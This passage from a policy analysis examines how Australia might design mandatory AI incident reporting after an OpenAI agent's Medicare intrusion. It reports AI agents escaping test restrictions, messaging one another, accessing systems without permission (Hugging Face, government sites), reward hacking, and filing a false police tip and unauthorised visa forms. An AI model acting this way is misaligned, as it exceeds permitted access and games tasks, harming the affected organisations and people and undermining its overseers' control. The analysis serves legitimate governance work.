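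The web form is meant for victims, though. It asks for the affected organisation's details and whether that organisation discovered the incident itself or heard about it from a third party. So the government expects outsiders to sometimes learn of an incident first, but leaves them to decide whether to report it. The listed incident types include ransomware, phishing and unauthorised access, but there is no option for an AI agent. A developer would have to explain the agent's role in a description of up to 1,000 characters.

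A report to the Australian Signals Directorate might not have reached the rest of the government either. According to the Department of Home Affairs, the directorate can't pass a report to the department unless the person filing it consents. The National Office of Cyber Security gets a copy only with the same consent.

OpenAI instead wrote to Services Australia's inbox for vulnerability tip-offs. Organisations set up such inboxes so that security researchers can warn them privately about a flaw and give them time to fix it. Reporting is voluntary, and the person who found the flaw decides when to write. The practice works best when that person has not exploited the flaw, but OpenAI's model had already used it to get in.

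An invitation to report does not create a legal obligation. Home Affairs had already advised critical infrastructure operators in March 2026 not to delay a report while they gathered more information, because they could send the details later. This was good advice for OpenAI too, but the company could ignore it without breaking any law.

### Did anyone say that OpenAI had broken a reporting rule?

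Officials criticised OpenAI's delay without citing a deadline it had missed. Marles called the delay "utterly unacceptable" and said a government taskforce would investigate whether the breach was illegal and whether current laws were fit for purpose, Xinhua reported. The Rapid Review later called the disclosure inadequate, which is not a finding that OpenAI broke a law. No Australian regulator appears to have publicly accused the company of breaking a reporting rule. Ministers had good reason to mention such a rule if they thought one applied, so their silence suggests that none did, but it doesn't settle the legal question.

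Much of the early legal debate, including VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) and Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), was about blame for the intrusion. Whether OpenAI had to report it to anyone is a separate question, because a company could commit a hacking offence that it had no duty to report, or have to report an accident for which no one was criminally to blame.

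The government's Rapid Review recommends developing options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny. Such an offence might punish a developer that did not stop its agent from breaking in, but it would not by itself require the developer to tell anyone. Without a reporting duty, it could even give the developer a reason not to disclose the break-in.

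## What would count as a reportable incident?

The government has not published a definition of a reportable incident. The nearest official wording is in the third recommendation of the Rapid Review, where PM&C advised ministers to consider AI safety reporting "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". A company could not tell from that phrase what it had to report. "Not limited to" leaves the list open, and "misaligned behaviour" sets no minimum severity, so it could cover anything an agent does that nobody asked for, from breaking into a hospital's records to deleting the wrong paragraph of a letter.

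In the September terms of reference, PM&C asked the reviewers about reporting requirements for AI-driven cyber incidents, cyber vulnerabilities that AI identifies, and AI safety incidents related to cyber security. Their recommendation is not limited to cyber security, so it could also cover a model that deceives the people testing it. The reviewers left vulnerabilities out of their examples, which is probably sensible because a model that finds a software flaw when its owner asked it to look for one is working as intended.

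Compulsory reporting was being discussed before the public knew about the Medicare breach. On 18 September, the journalist cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that the proposed national rules could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents. "Rogue" is no easier to apply than "misaligned", and lawmakers will have to replace both with a description of the events companies must report.

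### Does someone have to suffer harm?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes Australia, has published definitions that a drafter could borrow. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

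- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard, in the OECD's terms, is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Most near misses would be hazards.

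A law that covered only AI incidents in this sense might have missed the Medicare breach. It injured no one, and the agent seems to have taken no patient records. The government could argue that breaking into a server harms property, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had a decent case that the event was only a hazard. Ministers presumably want to hear about similar events, so the law will have to cover some hazards or list certain events as reportable even if they cause no harm. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer system would be an obvious choice, and Australia's critical infrastructure law already treats it as a cyber security incident.

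The OECD's categories also fit awkwardly with the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its online monitor of AI news, classes the event as an incident because it "qualifies as disruption of critical infrastructure". An AI system generated that entry, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. The classification seems right, but the reason is doubtful because a site where developers share models and code is hardly comparable to a power grid. The OECD's list of harms does not include intrusion as such, so the entry had to stretch one of the existing categories.

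The OECD followed its definitions with *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. Using them could save Australia some work and would make its reports easier to compare with other countries'. But they mainly cover what a report should contain, so Parliament would still have to decide which events require one.

The Rapid Review's fourth recommendation is that the government explore ways to support timely reporting of AI incidents "and near misses", such as legal protections for developers who disclose them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The third recommendation, on mandatory reporting, doesn't mention near misses. The reviewers may therefore have wanted the government to require companies to report incidents but only encourage them to report near misses,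 although the third recommendation's wording is open enough to allow the government to require both.

There is a good case for requiring companies to report at least some near misses. The agent's failed attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and its successful one at Medicare differed mainly in the websites' defences, so a government can learn about as much from the failure as from the success about what a model tends to do. But near misses are far more common than incidents, and a company would have to judge how close each one came to being an incident.

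Lawmakers could limit the number of reports by requiring a minimum amount of harm, but they would have to set it very low. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs by the Australian charity Good Ancestors, includes a survey in which 64 experts assessed AI threats to the country. The survey counted harm as "moderate" only if it involved more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or a cost above A$20 million. Those thresholds suit an assessment of national risks, but as a trigger for reporting they would exclude the Medicare breach by a wide margin.

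### Models and events inside the laboratory

A law limited to released models would miss much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the more capable model in the Hugging Face intrusion as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part with its usual refusals to help with hacking reduced for the test. Under such a law, lawyers could argue about whether a public model still counts as released when its developer runs it in the laboratory without its normal safeguards. Covering every model a company has trained would avoid that argument.

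Events that affect nobody outside the company are harder to classify. The Hugging Face case is a useful test because OpenAI later published a detailed chronology in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table below shows which event in that chronology would first have been reportable under increasingly narrow definitions.

| What the law covers | First reportable event | Date of event | When OpenAI noticed |
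|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised behaviour inside the company | An agent leaves a message for other agents | 12 May | Late May |
| A model escaping its restrictions | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | Late May |
| Disruption of the company's own systems | Agents cause an outage in an internal service | 4 July | By 5 July |
| Access to another organisation's system | An agent takes control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | 9 July | After an alert on 19 July |
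| Compromise of another organisation's infrastructure | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July |

Under the narrowest definition, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until 20 July, when its investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to the company's own agents. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier, on 16 July. A report would have been useful because the government would have learned whose models were responsible, but it would have come too late to serve as a warning. Under a definition that included escapes from restrictions, OpenAI could have had something to report in late May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

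OpenAI might still not have reported it. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. However, OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. They treated the outage as a security problem, fixed what they had found and resumed the tests. A broad legal definition would have helped only if it had led the company to tell its researchers which observations to pass on, and to whom. It might well have done so, because companies tend to build internal channels for events they can be fined for missing.

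The definition still can't include every instance of misaligned behaviour in a laboratory. Models in training often reward hack, meaning they complete a task in an unintended way to earn a higher score. According to OpenAI, most of these hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. Developers should track them, but a regulator would gain little from a separate notice of each.

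Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models had done. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and identified four cases of unauthorised access to real systems, all of which the company already knew about, and no others as serious. A regulator could read four reports carefully but could not make use of 9.2 million. A reasonable threshold would cover cases where a model gets past a control its developer set up to contain it, or acts without permission on someone else's system. That would exclude ordinary shortcuts and still include the events of late May.

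### Incidents with an unclear cause

A company often does not know at first why an incident happened. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If a law required reports only of misaligned behaviour, a company in that position could honestly say it had nothing to report until it finished its analysis. It would be safer to define incidents by what happened, such as a model entering a system without permission, and leave the cause to a later report.

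Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access raise the same problem in a different way. All four occurred during cyber security tests in which Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. How far Claude misbehaved is debatable, since it had been asked to attack what it was told were simulated targets, and much of the fault lay with the people who set up the tests. This made little difference to the organisations whose systems Claude entered, and the cases would count as agentic cyber incidents whoever was to blame.

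Good Ancestors distinguishes two kinds of failure that are often both called "misaligned". An "unreliable" agent pursues the goal it was given but does so incompetently, while an "unauthorised" agent competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. The charity's hypothetical example of an unauthorised agent is one that is asked for market research and breaks into confidential databases to get it. It wrote this ten months before an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal in search of statistics. Good Ancestors meant the categories to describe threats, not to trigger reporting, but anyone drafting a reporting rule would still have to decide whether incompetence counts, since an agent that invents the results of a security check could leave a hospital exposed without breaking into anything.

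Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows why a law limited to cyber incidents would be too narrow. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four types of behaviour by Claude on real websites: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form when it should not have, reaching data that was behind a token or a fee, and working around limits in one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

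Anthropic did not name the websites. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anyone can fill in a tip form, so this was probably not unauthorised access, and it damaged no computer system. It was clearly misaligned behaviour, though, and a false tip about a murder could in principle lead detectives to investigate an innocent person. Of the recommendation's two examples, the false tip would count only as misaligned behaviour, whereas Anthropic's four intrusions during testing fit better under agentic cyber incidents.

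The tip also shows the danger of letting developers judge how serious an event is. The site marked it as spam, and Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases it had identified as minimal. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If a law required companies to report only "significant" incidents and didn't define significance in some detail, the company would decide whether the police heard about a tip like this one.

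Sometimes someone other than the developer is running the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI notified GitHub, the developer platform that the agents had accessed, and contacted others affected. It acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

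A duty that applies only to frontier AI companies would not oblige government testers to report anything, including Australia's own AI Safety Institute, which has begun testing frontier systems. The law could require developers to report incidents involving their models once they learn of them, even if someone else was running the model. The institute could follow the same rules as a matter of policy.

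### Misuse and stolen models

Customers who use AI to commit crimes raise a different problem, because the model may be doing exactly what its user wants. Good Ancestors lists several cases that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, including a large extortion operation that used Anthropic's coding agent, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and ransomware that a criminal with only basic coding skills made with AI and offered for sale. The extortion operation would probably qualify as an agentic cyber incident if the agent carried out the intrusions. The job fraud would not qualify as one, and it wasn't misaligned behaviour either.

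Requiring reports of all misuse would make AI companies a general source of crime reports and have them pass on a good deal of information about their customers, but with no reports of misuse the government would lose an early view of how criminals use the most capable models. A compromise would be to require reports of misuse only where the model itself carried out a serious attack or gave substantial help towards a weapon capable of mass casualties.

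Even under a broad rule, developers could not report misuse they don't know about. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. Users can then remove the safety features and run the model on their own computers. The developer has no record of this use, so it can report only what it hears from others.

For developers that keep their weights private, theft of those weights would be among the most serious incidents. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take the copy back. Yet if a human hacker or a dishonest employee stole the weights, the theft would be neither misaligned behaviour nor an agentic cyber incident. The words "not limited to" in the recommendation leave room to include such thefts. It would be odd for the law to require a company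 to maintain security controls but not to report when they had failed to protect its most valuable asset.

Drafters would also have to decide whether companies must report possible theft of model weights or only confirmed theft. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. An intruder with such access may be able to copy files or delete the evidence. If the law required a report only when a company had proof of copying, a company with poor records would have less to report than one with good records. The law could remove that advantage by requiring a report whenever someone gained unauthorised access that could have let them copy the weights.

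### What link to Australia?

The government has not said whether frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to report incidents that happen elsewhere. If the rule covered only incidents that affect someone in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach but probably not the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic would not have had to report the false tip in Philadelphia.

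Limiting reports to incidents that affect someone in Australia would keep their number small and be easy to justify to a foreign company. But it would exclude nearly every event inside a developer's laboratory, because an agent that escapes its restrictions on a server in the United States has not yet affected anyone in Australia. If the law also covered near misses, requiring an Australian victim would largely undo that coverage.

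The reviewers' own reasoning supports a wider rule. PM&C cited incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed outside Australia as evidence that more were likely. An incident abroad can also be the first sign of an unnoticed one in Australia, as the Hugging Face intrusion was for the Medicare breach.

At the other extreme, Australia could ask for reports of every incident worldwide. The regulator would receive many reports about systems it has no responsibility for, often duplicating reports to other governments. The law could instead require prompt notice of any incident that affects Australia, and of incidents elsewhere only if they are severe or involve a model that Australians can use. The condition about availability would need an exception for research models, since neither the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion nor the one that entered Medicare was available to the public.

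### Risks that a company finds in testing

A developer may discover a danger before anything has gone wrong, for example when a model scores highly on a test of how well it can break into software. If the test runs as planned and the model stays within its limits, there is no incident, even though a criminal might use that ability.

The same test can produce both such a discovery and an incident. The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion was meant to measure how capable OpenAI's models were at hacking. A high score would have been a finding about risk, and the agents' escape from the test environment was an incident. In a later review, OpenAI also found something that doesn't fit neatly into either category: complex forms of cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. There may have been no single moment in that run worth reporting, but the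 trend would have interested a regulator.

The duty to notify the government of incidents would probably not cover such findings, because the announcement treats risk separately. The Guardian's list of the six obligations, which Bot Mutiny reproduces, includes identifying and managing serious risks associated with a company's models. That obligation fits such findings best, but as described, it does not include telling the government about the risks.

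Two of the other obligations would help only indirectly. A published safety framework would not reveal that the developer had recently found a dangerous capability. Independent evaluators might discover one, but the government has not said whether they would report to the regulator or to the developer. Based on the information released so far, a developer could learn that an unreleased model was dangerous, restrict access to it and meet every obligation without promptly telling the government.

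The bill could close this gap by requiring companies to notify the regulator when a test result reaches a level they have defined as dangerous in their own safety frameworks. That duty should probably be separate from incident reporting, since a test result may take weeks to check, while the victim of a break-in needs to be told immediately.

The last of the six obligations would require companies to respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes. The definition of an incident could be kept up to date in a similar way. Parliament could put the main categories in the Act, such as unauthorised access, escape from a developer's restrictions and theft of model weights, and let the regulator add detailed examples and thresholds in standards that it can revise. Companies would be less certain about their future duties, but the regulator could add incidents that a list drafted in early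 2026 might well have left out, such as an agent breaking into a government website to look up spending on skin medicines.

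## How fast, to whom and under what penalty would a company report?

The government has not set a deadline for reports, and neither the ministers' statements nor the review's recommendations give a number of hours or days. Albanese has said "rapidly", and in the Rapid Review, PM&C advised ministers to consider "time-bound" reporting. Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs and Cyber Security, went furthest, telling the press conference on 10 November that mandatory reporting would help ensure that when AI goes rogue, "the reporting occurs and occurs immediately", as White reported.

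Taken literally, "immediately" would require a company to report before it knew whether anything serious had happened. "Rapidly" would leave a court to decide, long afterwards, whether the company had been quick enough. Australian privacy law already leaves that decision to courts, and in the pathology company's case the court ruled about three years after the late notice. A fixed time limit is easier to follow and to enforce, though some companies would treat it as permission to wait until the last hour. Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring notice as soon as practicable, and in any case within a set number of hours.

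### When would the deadline start?

A fixed time limit could start when the incident occurs, when the company detects it, or when someone confirms it. This choice can matter more than the number of hours. The table below applies a hypothetical 72-hour limit to the Medicare breach. Critical infrastructure operators already have that limit for most cyber incidents.

| Event that starts the 72 hours | Date of event | Report due | Timing of OpenAI's email of 10 September |
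|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the agent gets into the Medicare service | 19 June | 22 June | About 80 days late |
| Detection: OpenAI's security team records the incident | 12 August at the latest | 15 August at the latest | About 26 days late, or more |
| Confirmation: Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 18 September | About 8 days early |

OpenAI could not have met the first of these deadlines, because it did not know about the breach until August. A deadline that runs from the incident would in effect punish a company for failing to notice it. That would have some justification here, since OpenAI had the records and was not looking at them, but the planned obligation to maintain security controls seems a better place to require monitoring. A company that discovered an incident seven weeks after the reporting deadline would also have less reason to report it quickly.

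If the reporting period started when the victim confirmed the breach, OpenAI would have complied with the law, because Services Australia began checking for a weakness only after it read OpenAI's email. Such a deadline could never force a developer to tell a victim who knows nothing. Starting the period when the developer confirms the breach would be a little better, but a company could still postpone its deadline by investigating slowly. OpenAI has given no date on which it considered the breach confirmed, and it has admitted that it held back its notice to finish investigating.

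Starting the reporting period when OpenAI detected the incident, rather than when Services Australia confirmed it, would have brought the Medicare report forward by at least 34 days. Shortening the limit from 72 hours to 12 would have brought it forward by two and a half days. Parliament may well spend more time debating the number of hours because it is easier to explain.

Drafters would still have to define detection. Anthropic's automated scan flagged 9.2 million old transcripts, almost all harmless, so a reporting period that started with every automated flag would be useless. It could instead start when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable incident, whether or not it knows the cause. The law should also cover what the company ought to have known, as the guidance for critical infrastructure operators does, so that a developer couldn't delay reporting by leaving its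 alerts unread.

One search can also uncover several incidents. According to the OpenAI statement that Gibson reproduces, the company's review identified the activity at all four Australian government bodies in mid-August. If all four events had been reportable, a 72-hour limit from detection would have made the notices due within days of each other. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare received its notice on 24 September, two weeks after Services Australia did. A company with many victims will reasonably want to deal with the worst cases first, but a brief notice to the government could cover all of them.

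Repeated behaviour makes it harder to say when an incident starts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. If the law treated all 20 as one incident and started the reporting period when the incident ended, a developer that noticed the first application straight away could wait until August to report it. It would be simpler to require a report on the first application and updates on any that followed.

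### Who would receive the report?

Albanese spoke of notifying "the government", but several government bodies have reason to want a report. In White's account, companies would notify the new AI safety regulator. The recipient won't be settled until the text of a bill is available. The table lists the main bodies that could receive reports.

| Possible recipient | Role | What it could do with a report |
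|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulator (planned) | Enforce the six obligations | Check whether the company had met them |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Receives cyber incident reports and gives technical help | Help the victim and warn others with the same weakness |
| AI Safety Institute | Tests frontier models | Study why the model behaved as it did |
| National Cyber Security Coordinator | Coordinates the federal response to major cyber incidents | Bring in other agencies and brief ministers |
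| The affected organisation | Runs the system that the agent entered | Close the way in and check for damage |

The affected organisation has the most urgent need to know about an incident, but the announcement mentions only notifying the government. In the Medicare case, the victim was part of the government. If an agent broke into a private hospital, though, a developer could comply with the duty as announced by telling the federal government and leaving the hospital to find out from officials. OpenAI has promised to tell affected Australian agencies promptly and directly, but that promise doesn't cover private hospitals. The bill could require companies to notify the victim as well, unless the police or the regulator asked them to wait.

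The Australian Signals Directorate already has a reporting line and staff who handle intrusions, but it is an odd recipient for reports of misaligned behaviour that harms no computer system. If a model gave someone real help with a biological weapon, health officials and police would need to know before cyber security staff. The reviewers seem to have had such cases in mind when they asked other emergency agencies to reassess their plans by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

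Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent safety assessments of AI models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It would be wasteful to withhold incident reports from the institute, because one developer's report might suggest a test to run on every other developer's models. The institute may need more staff first. EconoTimes reported that the reviewers asked the institute to consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation.

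Marles said the obligations were also meant to increase collaboration among cyber security bodies, naming the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber security centre and the National Office of Cyber Security. He did not say which of them a company should contact first.

#### A single reporting point

With one reporting point, a company would file only once. A duty officer would take the report at any hour, decide what kind of event it described, and send copies to whoever needed them under rules agreed in advance. A report of an intrusion might go to the Australian Signals Directorate and the victim within the hour, while a report of a model deceiving its testers could go to the AI Safety Institute the next morning.

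The Medicare breach shows why the officer on duty matters. According to Information Age, Services Australia had a 24-hour Cyber Security Operation Centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A company trying to understand an incident overseas should not have to guess which of a department's inboxes staff monitor at night.

A single reporting point would need legal authority to share what it received without the company's consent. The Australian Signals Directorate currently has to obtain that consent, and a company in trouble might refuse it. A single office could also become a bottleneck, which is another reason to make companies contact the victim directly.

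In the United States, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael of the Department of War in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Australia has not publicly given anyone that job. The Office of AI might be a natural choice, at least until the regulator exists, because it is already coordinating the wider standards.

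#### Reporting in stages

A very short deadline works only if the first report can be incomplete. In a staged system, the company first sends a brief notice with the facts needed to act: which system the model entered, when and how it got in, whether it still has access, and whom to call. Within days or weeks, the company adds what it has learned and corrects any errors in the notice. It later submits a final report on the cause and what it has changed. Critical infrastructure operators already do something similar when they report by phone and send a written record later.

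OpenAI's email would have been a decent first notice if the company had sent it in August. It said that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. That was enough for staff to start checking and repairing the system. The email was five paragraphs long, and Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian Australia report that OpenAI used AI to help write it, so writing it can't explain much of the delay.

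After a company's first notice, the law could require it to correct errors, such as the email's mistaken assurance about credentials, as soon as it finds them. The law should probably also excuse honest mistakes in the first notice, because a company that feared a fine for every early error would go back to waiting until it was certain.

A company's final report about itself has limits. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that existing rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the industry learns from them. Some recent incidents, including OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, led to voluntary investigations. GovAI says these produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was narrow.

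The Australian plan includes independent evaluation of models, which tests how a model behaves now. But to investigate an incident, the regulator would need the power to demand the logs, the instructions the agent received and access to the staff who were on duty, as well as people able to interpret that evidence. Information Age reported that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for those who investigate serious AI incidents. The society's chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where such people were in the plan.

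### Protection for those who disclose

A company that reports an incident gives the government evidence of its own failures. In the Rapid Review's fourth recommendation, PM&C addresses this problem by asking the government to look for ways to get companies to report incidents and near misses promptly. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the recommendation, one possibility is to protect disclosures by AI developers and others in a way "analogous to existing Limited Use protections".

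Parliament created those protections in 2024 to persuade victims of cyber attacks to ask for help promptly instead of waiting for legal advice. They cover information that an organisation voluntarily gives to the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyber incident. Officials may use the information to help the organisation respond, to reduce the risk to others and to brief ministers. They may not use it to investigate or penalise the organisation for breaching civil or regulatory law, such as the Privacy Act. Courts generally can't admit the information as evidence against the organisation either.

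Limited use protects a company much less than immunity would. A regulator can still investigate the same incident and use its own powers to demand the same documents from the company. People who suffered harm can still sue and rely on other evidence. The ban on using the information for enforcement has an exception for criminal law, so police may treat a disclosure as a lead even though prosecutors generally can't put it before a court. An organisation that knowingly gives officials false information can still be prosecuted.

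Adapting the protection to AI would take more than adding "AI incident" to the existing Acts. Parliament wrote the rules for organisations that an incident affects, usually the victims of an attack. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have been the obvious organisation to protect, while OpenAI's position was closer to the intruder's. The public will readily accept leniency towards a hospital that criminals have attacked, but may be less willing to extend it to a company whose agent carried out the attack, even if the practical case for learning the facts quickly is just as good.

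The present rules also mainly protect voluntary disclosures, whereas the planned duty would be compulsory. The protection therefore best fits near misses, if the government encourages companies to report them but doesn't require it. A developer whose agent had tried and failed to enter a government system could then tell officials without giving a regulator grounds for a fine. But Parliament has already set similar limits on how officials can use the ransom payment reports that some businesses must make, and the government could extend such limits to mandatory AI reports.

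It is harder to settle what the new regulator could do with a protected report. Suppose OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach in August under the planned obligations, with a protection modelled on the limited use rule also in force. The regulator would have learned that an experimental model without full safeguards had reached the open internet and run commands on a federal server. It might reasonably suspect that OpenAI had breached the obligation to maintain security controls. Under a strict version of the protection, the regulator could not use the report to start an enforcement case, even though it might never have known about the possible case without the report.

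The government could avoid this problem by having a body other than the regulator receive protected reports, as the Australian Signals Directorate does today. The regulator would then lose its best source of information about whether companies were meeting their obligations. A weaker protection would let the regulator use a report to decide what to investigate, but require it to prove any breach from documents it obtained separately. Companies would find that less reassuring, though they would know that a candid early notice could not itself be used as evidence. Under either version, the regulator would still need the power to penalise late, false or missing reports in order to enforce the duty.

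The words "and others" could extend the protection to outside testers and researchers, cloud companies that host the models, and a developer's own employees. But an employee who reports a hidden incident mostly needs protection from dismissal and from lawsuits by the employer, which a rule about how the government uses information would not provide.

### Fines

Information Age lists failure to notify the government rapidly among the breaches that could attract the "significant penalties" Albanese promised. The government has not given an amount. On 21 November, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) described the civil penalties as yet to be specified.

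The existing penalties would do little to deter a frontier AI company. A critical infrastructure operator that fails to report risks a fine of 50 penalty units, which is tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI has said it is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its records for incidents. If the new penalty were about the same size as the existing one, a company could save money by abandoning the search and paying the fine.

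Lawmakers could instead set the maximum penalty as a share of the company's revenue, or fine the company for each day a report is late. A daily fine suits this duty well because it gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason to report quickly. With a single fixed fine, that company would have little more to lose by never reporting.

### Criminal charges

The Rapid Review's eighth recommendation goes beyond fines. It advises the Attorney-General's Department to consider changes to the criminal law together with the federal police, Home Affairs and others. Two options appear in Bot Mutiny's account, and the government could pursue either or both:

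- criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance";
- a separate "failure to prevent" offence, for a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The first option could apply directly to reporting. A company that missed a deadline by a day would presumably face a civil penalty, while one that deliberately concealed a serious intrusion might face prosecution. "Egregious" would need a definition, since people must be able to know fairly precisely what a criminal offence prohibits. The definition could plausibly include knowing concealment and destruction of records.

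The second option is an offence of failing to prevent harm. Ordinary hacking offences generally require some form of intention or knowledge, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the agent to enter the Medicare service. Comparing an AI system to a gun, Burke said at the press conference that there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". This offence would avoid much of that argument, because prosecutors would look at the company's precautions instead of its intentions.

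Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company can be guilty if someone acting on its behalf bribes a foreign official, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The wording of the AI proposal instead appears to make the absence of reasonable steps part of the offence, so prosecutors would normally have to prove it. That could be difficult when the company has most of the evidence and nearly all of the expertise.

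It is unclear how a court would have decided the Medicare case under such an offence. Prosecutors could point out that OpenAI ran a model without its usual safeguards, gave it live internet access and did not notice for weeks what it had done. They could add that the company introduced tighter controls soon afterwards, which suggests they were feasible. OpenAI could reply that few people expected a request for public statistics to end in a break-in. It might also dispute whether the conduct was "harmful", since Albanese described the direct implications as minor.

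#### Should executives face prosecution?

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable. Bot Mutiny quotes him telling the Guardian that Australia and other countries had tried fining these companies, but that they are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". An executive cannot treat the possibility of prison as a business expense, and a chief executive who faced it would probably make sure that staff reported incidents to senior management.

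The "failure to prevent" offence in the eighth recommendation, as described, applies to the company. A company cannot go to prison, so a conviction would usually end in a fine, the penalty Walsh considers inadequate. A conviction would carry more stigma than a civil penalty, and the company might lose government contracts, but Parliament would have to make individuals liable as well to meet his objection. The option on egregious non-compliance might do so, since its wording does not specify who would face the penalties.

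However, fear of prosecution may discourage the disclosures that the reporting duty is meant to produce. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching its own old records. If such a search could send a company's executives to prison, its lawyers may advise a narrower one, and staff may become reluctant to write down what they see. A company that does find something would have a strong reason to investigate fully before saying anything, which is how OpenAI lost at least four weeks.

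Copying limited use protection would not remove this fear, because its exception for criminal law would let police read a company's report and begin an investigation from it. Personal liability would complicate reporting further, because under Australian law individuals, unlike companies, can generally refuse to provide information that might incriminate them. An executive who had to sign an incident report might claim that privilege unless the law removed it, and laws that remove it usually limit how prosecutors can use the answers.

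The two positions conflict less if the most serious charges are for knowingly concealing an incident, because that threat encourages companies to report, whereas the threat of prosecution for the incident itself discourages them. Parliament could create the concealment offence first and apply it to individuals, as Walsh suggests. If it later added an offence of failing to prevent harm, it could treat a prompt report as evidence in the company's favour. The concealment offence would still deter companies only if there was some chance of discovery. Victims often can't see what an agent has done, so in many cases discovery would depend on whether an employee was willing to speak and whether the protections in the fourth recommendation covered that person.

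## How does the plan compare with the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. One applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of how people use them, for example to screen job applicants or assess credit. This duty has more in common with the guardrails for high-risk AI that Australia proposed in 2024 and then dropped than with the current plan. The other duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is much closer to Australia's current plan because it falls on roughly the same companies.

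*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, around the time the EU's rules began to apply.

### What is a serious incident?

Companies have to report "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) of the Act defines by their consequences. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

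- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

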